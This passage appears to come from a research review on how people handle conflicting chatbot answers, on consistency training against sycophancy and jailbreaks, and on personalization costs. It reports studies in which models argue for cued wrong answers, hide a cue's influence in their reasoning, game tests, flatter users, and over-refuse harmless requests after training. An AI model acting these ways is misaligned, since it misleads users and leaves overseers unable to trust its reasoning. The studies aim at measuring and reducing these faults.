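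Kim and colleagues couldn't measure this downside, since none of their explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured it over many more decisions in *More Isn't Always Better*. They had workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site make 50 predictions each about one of three things: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The workers made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and predicted again. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

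The table shows what happened when a worker's first prediction conflicted with the advice, or with the majority's advice if there were three advisers.

| What the worker did | Task | One adviser | Three who agreed | Three who split two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Income | 49% | 21% | 60% |
| | Reoffending | 73% | 42% | 75% |
| | Dating | 56% | 32% | 65% |
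| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | Income | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| | Reoffending | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| | Dating | 42% | 59% | 37% |

Workers were much more likely to keep their first answer, whether it was right or wrong, when one of the three programs advising them dissented than when all three agreed. Among workers who had first disagreed with the panel, 53% to 57% of final answers were right when the panel was unanimous, and 47% to 51% when it was split. The comparison is a little unfair to split panels because the researchers didn't control when the programs disagreed, which probably happened more often on harder cases.

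Three advisers improved accuracy more than one did on two of the three tasks, but five did no better than one on any of them. When five advisers split three to two, their advice no longer improved the workers' predictions, and it left the workers less confident on two of the tasks.

### Agreement reassures more than conflict warns

The table also suggests that unanimity changes behaviour more than disagreement does. On the dating task, workers kept 56% of their right answers after wrong advice from a single adviser and a similar share, 65%, when a panel split two to one. They kept only 32% when the panel was unanimously wrong.

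In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly. They had GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable, once from photographs, once from the car's specifications and once from both. Then 240 German-speaking adults with experience buying or evaluating used cars judged 16 listings each. All saw the model's verdict from both sources combined, but only half also saw its verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone. The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed.

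When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them made people trust the model more. Participants rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time if they saw the partial verdicts and 37.5% if they didn't. Those who saw them also accepted right advice more often, 80.0% of the time rather than 70.8%. When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants rejected wrong advice 46.7% of the time if they saw the conflict and 46.2% if they didn't.

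Only eight of the listings in each group came with wrong advice, and participants never learned whether their decisions had been right. They might have paid more attention to conflicts if they had learned from experience that conflicts often meant errors. People reacted more strongly to conflict in a study by Lu and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues cite. There, a second opinion that disagreed with an AI system made people rely on the system less, whether or not it was right.

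Both partial verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence, as it is when one chatbot gives the same answer twice. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times. Asking again can therefore make an error more convincing if the model repeats it.

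A company that displayed several answers to every question would run the same risk. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. Users would then not see the verdicts agree, though they might soon learn that no warning means agreement. Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer if the model is right more than 90% of the time, and two if it is less accurate.

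### Choosing between conflicting answers

Many people settle a conflict by choosing the answer that appears most often. One participant in the Nobel experiment was confident of the wrong answer because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages." Like the automatic vote described earlier, this method usually fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time.

Lee and colleagues asked each participant three questions about passages they had read. Average scores were similar whether the passages conflicted or agreed. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were right, conflict raised the scores of people who read two passages but had no clear effect on those who read three. This may be because two conflicting answers have no majority. The researchers suspect that readers of three passages relied on the majority and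 skimmed the rest. Readers did worse on the main question when a wrong passage came first.

A few participants preferred the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. Others chose the answer that matched their own first guess, which is sensible for someone who knows the subject but also preserves misconceptions. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research finding that people may examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If the man on the all-meat diet gets two conflicting answers about cholesterol, he may well keep the comforting one, and a model that varies its answers also lets him ask until he hears what he wants.

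Participants who read conflicting passages also rated the model as less capable. That is reasonable when a model gives different answers about which country has the most laureates, but a person who generalizes from that inconsistency may ignore good answers on other subjects. Some participants thought conflicting information had confused the model. They didn't realize that a model can produce different answers by chance, which gives companies a reason to explain why their chatbots' answers vary.

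### How often people check

These experiments showed people the conflicting answers. Outside the laboratory, people have to look for a second answer themselves, and surveys suggest that most do. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67.3% of 153 respondents, nearly all of them frequent chatbot users, said they double-check information before acting on it, and 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. But most respondents were young students, many of them in computing or engineering, and people tend to overstate good habits.

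In Kim and colleagues' study, four of the eight responses each participant saw included links to sources, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Checking seemed to help. When Theta's answer was wrong, people who clicked a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click any.

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six hard questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. They could also use any website or other chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Overall, 28% of participants opened no other source. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never visited one.

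Checking therefore depended largely on personal habit. Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so they spent much of their effort confirming correct answers. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, including the right ones. People probably check less often than these figures suggest, because every question came with a search button and many people had dropped out rather than install the extension.

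Participants less often compared one AI system's answer with another's. On any one question, between 18% and 25% of them opened another AI source, such as a different chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, and 59% never did. People who used these sources more tended to be more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more. People who are good at finding answers may simply be more likely to use them.

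Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy. This may be because Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, the chatbot wrongly answered "Venezuela" to a question about plant diversity, and Wikipedia also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the right answer. The researchers also found that many participants started from the chatbot's answer and looked for sources that agreed with it. Someone who starts with "Venezuela" and finds one page that supports it may stop there.

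Questioning the same chatbot again seldom changed anyone's mind. In the think-aloud study, participants used follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong, and then answered their questions a second time. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. But one participant noticed that ChatGPT had dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, asked three more rounds of questions to resolve the conflict, and reached the right answer.

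### Testing groups instead of individuals

All these experiments score individuals, but the claim that variation hides errors is about groups, and none of the experiments tests it.

In the closest study, *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI system judge the same case independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing a person the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time, and the second person tended to side with it when it was right, whereas people shown its advice seldom changed their minds. However, the first person and the AI often agreed when the AI was wrong, so the second person was not consulted. The study compares ways to combine judgments and does not compare uniform answers with varying ones.

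A direct test could use groups of 10 people and 12 questions that about 15% of people can answer without help.

1. Each member answers every question alone and states how confident they are.
2. Each member then receives an answer from what appears to be a chatbot. In uniform groups, six questions have the same wrong answer for everyone and six have the right answer for everyone. In varying groups, every question has the wrong answer for five members and the right answer for the other five, chosen at random.
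3. Half the groups of each kind can open a page that lists the answers all the members received. The other groups have no contact with one another's answers.
4. Any member can dispute an answer. A moderator looks up the disputed question and sends the correct answer to the whole group. A member who disputes a right answer loses a small part of their payment, so that nobody disputes everything.
5. Each member gives a final answer to every question.

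Both kinds of group receive 60 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so any difference in what they catch comes from how the errors are distributed, not their number. The researchers should rotate which questions have wrong answers in the uniform groups, in case some errors are easier to spot than others.

The main score would be the share of the 60 wrong answers that members no longer believe at the end. The researchers should also report how many of the 60 right answers members rejected, because a group could score well by distrusting everything. They should record who opened the shared page, too. If varying groups do badly because nobody looked at the page, the remedy is a better display, but it may not help if members looked and chose the wrong answer.

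If 15% of people know the right answer, there is an 80% chance that at least one member of a uniform group of ten knows it when all ten read the wrong one (1 − 0.85¹⁰). In a varying group, only five members read the wrong answer, so the chance that one of them knows the right one is 56% (1 − 0.85⁵). Uniform groups therefore have an advantage when members can't share, but only if the people who know the right answer dispute the wrong one. In the Nobel experiment, 18 of the 19 people who started with the right answer abandoned it.

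The researchers could use another set of varying groups to test what happens when the answer depends on who asks. They would give the right answers first to members who had already answered correctly, and hand out the rest at random. This would reproduce the earlier example in which the 50 experts never see the error.

The study would have to be large because each group counts as one observation. Suppose the share of errors corrected has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among groups of the same kind. Detecting a 15-point difference between two kinds of group with 80% probability would then take about 28 groups of each kind, or 1,120 people for the four main conditions. Testing whether the shared page helps varying groups 15 points more than it helps uniform ones would take twice as many people.

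If uniform groups correct more errors without the page and varying groups correct more with it, a company should either make its model's answers uniform or give users an easy way to compare them. If varying groups do worse even with the page, the case for uniform answers is much stronger. If uniform groups do no better than varying groups without the page, the most likely reason is that members who knew the answer deferred to the chatbot, so making answers uniform would do little good unless the company also persuaded knowledgeable users to speak up.

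## Training a model to answer alike

A company that wants its model to give everyone the same answer has to train it to do so, because ordinary training doesn't penalize the model for contradicting itself. Consistency training adds that penalty. In most versions, the model learns to repeat an answer it produced itself, so nobody has to know the right one. This makes the training cheap, but it also means the model can learn to give everyone a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

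### Scoring agreement as well as quality

Pres and colleagues describe the general goal as finding the parameters θ that maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂)].

Here L(θ) is the ordinary training objective, such as the probability the model assigns to a set of reference answers. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are related, for example the same question from two people, and y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers. The score φ is 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict. E averages φ over many pairs, and λ sets the weight given to agreement.

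If λ, the penalty for each conflict, is too large, a model can score better by declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings each. It gets both answers right on 60 questions, one right and one wrong on 30, and gives the same wrong answer twice on 10. With one point for each right answer, it scores 150 − 30λ. A model that declines every question scores zero, which is higher if λ is more than 5. To prevent such trivial solutions, Pres and colleagues recommend also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training at the end and limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour.

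A model can also end the 30 conflicts by giving the wrong answer both times. It then scores 120, which beats the original model if λ is more than 1. Giving the right answer both times would score 180, so training favours right answers if the developer has an answer key for those questions. Without a key, both ways of ending the conflicts score the same. Developers often have no key, since the main attraction of consistency training is that it doesn't need one.

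### Copying the answer to a clean question

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method. The model first answers a question that contains no hint about the answer. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as a user's guess, and trains the model to give its original answer to the altered question.

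For example, the clean question might be "Where did the painter Anne Redpath die?", and the model answers "Edinburgh". The altered version is "I'm fairly sure it was London, but where did the painter Anne Redpath die?", and the training target is still "Edinburgh". The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

−ln π(y | x′),

where x′ is the question with the cue, y is the clean answer, and π is the probability that the model gives to y after reading x′. If the model gives "Edinburgh" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.2. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on whether Edinburgh is correct. If the clean answer had been "Southampton", the same training would teach the model to answer "Southampton" even to someone who had correctly suggested Edinburgh.

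Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with as many ordinary instructions so that it wouldn't forget how to follow them. The cue pointed to a random option, which was sometimes the right one, so that the model would learn to ignore suggestions rather than contradict them. The researchers then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong option when the user suggested it. On kinds of question they hadn't used in training, this effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3. Training the model on its own answers to questions without cues reduced the effect only to 16.

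The training also helped with eight cues the model hadn't seen, such as a black square printed beside the right answers in the worked examples and beside a wrong option in the real question. The average effect of these cues fell from 43 points to 27. But the effect of an argument for the wrong option fell only from 67 points to 59, and the model's preference based on the order of two texts hardly changed. A developer who trains against one cue therefore still has to test the others.

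Chua and colleagues were especially concerned about wrong answers with convincing explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 first reasoned that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favoured a different option, it reasoned that the oil would break down and increase the nutrients. On one exam, 27.2% of its responses to prompts with cues argued logically for the suggested wrong answer, and training reduced this to 15.1%. Readers are unlikely to catch such errors from a single response, because nothing in it looks wrong.

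### Matching the model's internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed training the model's internal activity instead of its answers. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In activation consistency training, the developer compares these numbers for the ending that the two prompts share, which in the Redpath example is "where did the painter Anne Redpath die?" The loss is the average of

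‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and shared positions. Here h(x′) is the activations for the question with the cue, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations for the clean question. The training pushes the two sets of numbers together without ever showing the model an answer.

Before training anything, the researchers tested the idea by copying clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed questions with a misleading suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%.

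They then trained larger models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to resist wrong suggestions and jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the results for Gemini in percent, with training against suggestions in the first two columns and separate training against jailbreaks in the last two.

| Training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Correct on a general exam | Complied with disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests that look harmful |
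|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 98.1 |
| Copying clean answers | 89.2 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 73.1 |
| Matching activations | 86.7 | 87.8 | 52.2 | 95.2 |

Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so it had little room to improve, and the gain from matching activations was within the margin of error. Both methods slightly lowered Gemini's exam score. With Gemma 3 27B, however, both methods raised resistance to suggestions from 68% to about 80% and slightly raised the exam score.

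Training on clean answers nearly eliminated compliance with the disguised requests, but the model then refused more than a quarter of harmless requests. This is a partial form of the trivial solution, since a model that refuses more often is also more consistent. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would help, but they left them out to compare the methods on their own.

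Training a model on another model's answers can hurt its performance far more than training it on its own. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers that the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the clean questions, Gemini's exam score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### Correcting the model as it writes

A model that copies prepared answers may learn what those answers look like and still follow the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, therefore had the model write its own answer to the question with the cue, and corrected that. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, sees only the clean question and records how probable it finds each piece of the answer. The score for piece t is

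δₜ = ln pₜ(student, with the cue) − ln pₜ(teacher, without it),

where the student is the copy being trained. If the student gives "London" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is ln 6, or 1.8, and training makes "London" less likely. If the student gives "Edinburgh" 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is −0.7, and training makes "Edinburgh" more likely. The student writes new answers throughout training, so the corrections apply to mistakes that it currently makes.

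One test question asks how inflation affects saving and includes the false statement "THE ANSWER IS C". After training on prepared answers, Qwen3-8B still chose C and explained that inflation forces households to save more. After on-policy training, it chose the correct option, that inflation discourages saving.

The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs of questions. Before training, the models chose the suggested wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average. Training on prepared answers reduced this to 11.2%, and on-policy training reduced it to 8.1%. The two methods differed more in their side effects. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, lost between 15 and 35 percentage points on three tests of science, mathematics and following instructions when it learned from prepared answers. With on-policy training, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. The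 main drawback of on-policy training is the computing power it requires, since the model has to write new answers at every step.

Accuracy rose on questions with a misleading cue but hardly changed on clean ones. This is expected, because the teacher is the original model answering clean questions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method adds no new knowledge, so it works only if some version of the prompt already leads the teacher to behave well.

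### Hiding the influence of a cue

When a model follows a user's suggestion, it sometimes mentions this in its reasoning. A reader who sees "You suggested London, which seems plausible" has reason to be suspicious. The clean answer contains no such remark because it was given without a suggestion. A model trained to copy clean answers may therefore stop mentioning the suggestion while still following it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) call this obfuscation in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*.

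The effect appeared in both models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. After training on clean answers, the models mentioned the cue much less often in answers that had switched to the suggested option. The cue still affected some answers, but its effect was harder for a reader to notice.

The researchers' alternative, rate matching, trains only how often the model chooses the suggested option, and leaves the rest of the response free. Let p be the rate at which it chooses that option with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. Each response to the question with the cue earns the reward

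−(p − p₀)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested option and 0 otherwise. If the rates are 40% and 5%, choosing the suggested option earns −0.21 and avoiding it earns +0.14. The rewards shrink to zero as the rates converge, and mentioning the cue doesn't directly affect them.

Imran and colleagues trained the models on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on much harder questions with that cue and five others. On the five new cues, both methods reduced Llama's switches to the wrong option about equally, but only rate matching reduced GPT-OSS-20B's on average. Rate matching also largely preserved how often the models mentioned the cue, except when GPT-OSS-20B was given the kind of cue used in training. Neither method significantly changed accuracy on clean questions, but the questions were so hard that no model got more than a quarter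 right.

Rate matching needed 64 training questions, compared with 2,048 for the other method. But the model had to answer both versions of each question 128 times, for a total of 16,384 responses. Matching the rate of one answer can also leave other differences in place. If a model names London 5% of the time with and without a cue, it could still name Edinburgh less often and Southampton more often when the cue is present. The researchers describe an extension that matches the rates of all possible answers.

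### Choosing what to train

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared training a model's output with training three kinds of internal activity. Two of these were new: the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier word, and intermediate results within each layer. Both new methods reduced sycophancy much more than training the output did. On held-out questions, training attention reduced the effect of a user's suggestion to about 2% of its original size.

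The ranking of the methods reversed when pressure built up over a conversation. Some models produce increasingly distressed-sounding replies when a user rejects all their answers. Training the output nearly eliminated this problem in Gemma 3 27B, but all three internal methods made it worse. Those methods match activity only on text that the clean and altered prompts share, while this problem develops in the model's own replies. Developers may therefore need one method to make a model resist a single misleading remark and another to keep its answers the same over a long argument.

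Training against one problem can also make another worse. After training to stay calm under repeated rejection, Gemma complied with 87% of the jailbreaks in one test, up from 49%. Gautam and colleagues suggest it had learned to keep engaging with the user when it should have refused. Training on jailbreaks, by contrast, reduced the effect of users' suggestions by more than half. Scores on samples of two general ability tests barely changed after any of the training, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the rise in compliance with jailbreaks.

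To make answers consistent across differently worded questions, Choi trained three small models to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the same answer followed from both. He then tested them on RoParQ, his set of reworded questions. The table shows accuracy and XParaCon, his consistency score, before and after training.

| Model and subject | Accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|
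| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 |

On general knowledge, all three models became more accurate and more consistent. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but less consistent. A company that judged the mathematics results by consistency alone would have kept Llama's training and rejected Mistral's, even though only Mistral had become more accurate.

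### When the reference answer is wrong

All the methods that use a clean question as the reference assume that the model answers it well. Irpan and colleagues admit that their methods could otherwise train a model to be consistently unsafe. Such training could also make a model consistently wrong about facts. The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, each with only one plausible wrong answer, that a model answers once in clean form and once with a cue about the asker. It shows what happens if training makes the model give its clean answer every time.

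| Answers before training | Questions | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | Both right |
| Clean answer right, other wrong | 100 | Both right |
| Clean answer wrong, other right | 50 | Both wrong |
| Both wrong | 150 | Both wrong |

Average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80%, and all the contradictions disappear. But the number of questions on which both answers are wrong rises from 150 to 200. Some askers used to get the right answer on 50 of these, and now nobody does. These 50 might include questions that the model answered correctly only when the asker seemed to be a specialist.

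A clean answer can also be accurate but given for a bad reason. If a shopping assistant recommends its owner's brand of running shoe to anonymous customers, consistency training could teach it to recommend the same shoe to customers who have said they distrust the brand. Everyone would then get the same recommendation, which would still serve the owner first.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They trained 108 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, to have one of four faults each, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how two of these kinds changed the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs each.

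| Fault | Copying clean answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test instead of doing the task | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Harmful behaviour that spreads beyond its original subject | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

To make models sycophantic, the researchers trained them to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. They then tested whether the models would also confirm wrong answers, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Matching activations reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. Copying clean answers reduced it in 7 of 20, which could be due to chance. Across the methods, only a quarter of the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy.

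Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary and strengthens those that are stable. The models gamed tests in many different ways, but their sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise. Answers that a small and a large model wrote to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for gaming tests as for sycophancy. If factual errors behave the same way, consistency training will remove errors that vary from answer to answer and leave those the model repeats consistently, though the study didn't test this directly.

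These results seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the models each study started with. Ordinary models usually answer clean questions without flattery, but Africa and Mani's flawed models often flattered users even on those. A plain request for a greatest common divisor contains no opinion to agree with, so it isn't obvious how it could produce a sycophantic answer, though perhaps the models' habit of praise carried over.

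The risk also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, but hardly changed it in those that had. Most chatbots have been trained to follow instructions, so the study shows more convincingly that consistency training can strengthen an existing fault than that it will make an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic.

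Choosing the reference from several answers doesn't necessarily help. Africa and Mani prove that picking the highest-scoring answer makes bad behaviour more common if higher-scoring answers tend to be worse. For example, if a model is wrong 60% of the time and always more confident when it is wrong, the most confident of three answers will be wrong 93.6% of the time (1 − 0.4³). In their experiments, scores were usually only weakly related to bad behaviour, so this can't explain most of the effects. But several methods that chose or revised answers increased sycophancy, while training on a single answer without either step didn't.

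### Finding a better reference answer

Pres and colleagues recommend mixing questions with verified answers into consistency training, so that the model can't improve its score by repeating errors on those questions. In the earlier example with 100 questions, adding an answer key made it better to end the conflicts with the right answer at any value of λ. The protection is weaker for questions without verified answers, where consistency training is most useful.

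Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that keeps the model's behaviour on clean questions close to where it started. The reward prevents this reference behaviour from drifting during training, but it also helps preserve any wrong answers the model started with.

A developer can also choose reference answers by evidence. For their jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain harmful request. For factual questions, a developer could similarly use a clean answer only if a reliable source supports it. If the model tells anonymous askers "London" and art historians "Edinburgh", the developer should look up where Redpath died and use the answer the record supports, whoever received it.

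In on-policy training, a developer could put the evidence itself, such as Redpath's death record, in the teacher's prompt. Han and colleagues tried something similar with safety warnings. In one example, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The teacher's prompt also included a guideline against giving uncut cherry tomatoes to children under two, while the student's contained only the request. After training on such pairs, the models gave more of the relevant warnings on subjects they hadn't been trained on, and on-policy training did at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning on all three models. However, Han and colleagues were mostly getting the models to use facts they had already learned, so the results don't show that adding evidence to the teacher's prompt would correct a false belief.

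Using a stronger model to write the reference answers can backfire. When Africa and Mani replaced up to half of the reference answers for a flawed 8-billion-parameter model with answers from a 70-billion-parameter one, the training became less effective at reducing test-gaming. Answers from the original, unflawed 8-billion-parameter model made it more effective. This result and the damage that GPT-3.5's answers did to Gemini suggest using evidence to choose among the model's own answers where possible. Where the evidence doesn't settle a question, the reference answer should include that uncertainty for every user. To prevent constant hedging, the developer can require a definite answer wherever a source gives one.

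Whatever the reference, the developer needs to test accuracy alongside agreement, using questions that weren't in the training. Average accuracy isn't enough. In the example with 1,000 questions, it rose even though more questions had only wrong answers. The developer can learn more by counting how many questions went from conflicting answers to the same right answer, and how many to the same wrong one, which were 100 and 50 in that example. Africa and Mani also recommend searching for harmful behaviour after consistency training and not just before. The rise in successful jailbreaks that Gautam and colleagues found is a good reason to do so.

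### Losing the warning

In the same example, comparing the two answers would have exposed an error on 150 questions before training. After training, it would expose none, although the model still gets 200 questions wrong. A developer who took the lack of contradictions as a sign of accuracy would be wrongly reassured, because the training had left the comparison unable to reveal errors.

Readers may still catch some of these errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 askers, they are more likely to catch a wrong answer that reaches everyone than one that reaches only 200 people, though the first misleads five times as many people in the meantime. But if nobody who asks can recognize the error, as with a long-range forecast, the training has removed the only possible sign of it in the answers, which is disagreement between them.

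A developer can keep much of the benefit of that warning by looking for contradictions before the training. The developer can look up the facts behind the 150 questions with conflicting answers, and use each answer settled by evidence as a reference. It also makes sense to keep a copy of the model as it was before the training. When new questions arise, the developer can ask the old model under several wordings and personas, and investigate any question that gets conflicting answers, even if the new model gives everyone the same answer.

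## What sameness costs in personalization

Suppose two travellers ask a chatbot how to get from platform 1 to platform 4 at a station where most people take the footbridge. One has told it that she collects stamps, and the other that he uses a wheelchair. The chatbot should disregard her hobby but direct him to the lift, because he can't use the stairs. A model that has learned to ignore whatever people say about themselves would send both of them to the footbridge.

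A model can adapt to someone without changing what it asserts. A station has the same footbridge and lift whoever asks, but the model can suit its recommendation and tone to the traveller. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) shows that a system can adapt in this way. In 240 sessions, an AI adviser argued for a ranking that researchers had assigned, and in some sessions it adapted its style or used the person's circumstances. It covered about as much of the evidence with these adaptations as without them, and it argued for the assigned ranking every time. But because the ranking was assigned, the adviser never had to decide whether a personal detail should change its conclusion.

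### Measuring sameness and adaptation together

To find out whether a model can make that decision, a tester needs two sets of paired questions. Each pair asks the same thing with and without a detail about the asker. In one set, an expert has confirmed that the detail, like the stamp collection, is irrelevant. In the other, the detail should change the answer, and the expert has written down how. An answer that changes in the wrong way, such as one that sends the man in the wheelchair to a different staircase, doesn't count as correct.

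The table shows invented results for a model before and after consistency training, with 100 pairs in each set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail changes the answer | 15 | 3 |
| Relevant detail changes the answer correctly | 90 | 70 |
| Average score over both sets | 87.5% | 83.5% |

The average falls by only 4 points because the model now handles 97 of the irrelevant details correctly instead of 85. But the number of people who don't get an adaptation they need has tripled, from 10 to 30. If 80% of the pairs had irrelevant details, the average would rise from 86% to 91.6%. A tester who used only irrelevant details wouldn't see any of the missed adaptations.

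Keeping the two results apart also helps to show what the training did. The model may have become better at recognizing which details matter, or it may just have become more reluctant to use any of them. Psychologists separate these possibilities with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of relevant details that the model uses correctly, F is the share of irrelevant details that change its answer, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Before training, d′ is 1.28 + 1.04 = 2.32, and afterwards it is 0.52 + 1.88 = 2.40. The two values are almost the same, so the training made the model more cautious but hardly any better at judging relevance. The measure relies on simplifying assumptions about how the model decides, so it is only a rough guide.

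*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of an average hiding a loss. The researchers gave models 1,000 questions, half of which depended on the user's history and half of which were factual questions that the history shouldn't affect. With a user profile, Llama-3.1-8B got 47.2% of the personal questions right and only 17.2% of the factual ones. The researchers then removed the profile's influence whenever a detector flagged it as a threat to factual accuracy. The factual score rose to 80.8% and the average from 32.2% to 59.2%, but the personal score fell by about a fifth, to 37.6%.

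A stricter test requires the model to get both halves of a pair right. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs in which the user's preference and request stay the same and only the circumstances change. A model that always or never follows the preference fails every pair. In one pair, someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. The model should recommend hand-poured coffee if the user can afford it, and set the preference aside if the credit on the user's wristband covers only coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

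The eight models tested were right in both situations in 24% to 66% of pairs when they could choose from four written replies. When they had to write their own answers, they were right in both in only 4% to 18% of pairs, and they usually failed by following the preference both times. These results show that even models as recent as GPT-6 Astra adapt too readily. However, the researchers left out answers that covered both possibilities, such as one recommendation for someone alone and another for someone with company. Such conditional answers are often best when the model is unsure which situation applies.

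### What personalization can do to an answer

The broadest evidence on how personalization can worsen answers comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They tested 13 models on their benchmark, PRISK, which has 3,000 manually checked queries. The models received no information about the user, a profile, memories of earlier conversations, or both a profile and memories. The researchers measured how often a model mentioned personal details needlessly, how many useful options it left out, and how far it drifted towards the user's opinions. On average, personal information worsened these scores by 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%, respectively.

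The first figure makes personalization look worse than it is. A model that knows nothing about the user has no personal details to mention, so it gets a nearly perfect score. Many needless mentions of such details are also harmless. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined GDP correctly for a retired police officer, then added that GDP measures an economy's health much as crime statistics measure a city's safety.

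GPT-5.4 named 87% of the options that would have been useful to the user when it had no profile of them, and 34% when it had one. A short list of the three best options would also score badly, and many people would prefer it to a long one. But what the models omitted depended on traits such as gender, age and physical health, so some people missed useful advice because of who they were.

To find out why models sided with the user, the researchers took 1,000 queries that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each one with 20 personas. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three quarters of the personas got a sycophantic answer. Only 5.5% of the queries produced sycophantic answers for a quarter of the personas or fewer. The researchers also reversed users' stated preferences, so that someone who had favoured A now favoured B, and 94.8% of the sampled responses switched sides.

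On most of these queries, the models would flatter almost anyone, and the persona's preference determined which opinion they endorsed. This is why the tendency to agree seldom depended on the persona, even though the answers nearly always followed the persona's preference. A developer should therefore look for the kinds of question that lead to flattery before looking for the kinds of user who receive it.

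These queries concerned opinions and choices, so the 94.8% is not a rate of factual error. Some answers should flip when a person's preference flips, because advice may differ between people as long as it rests on the same facts.

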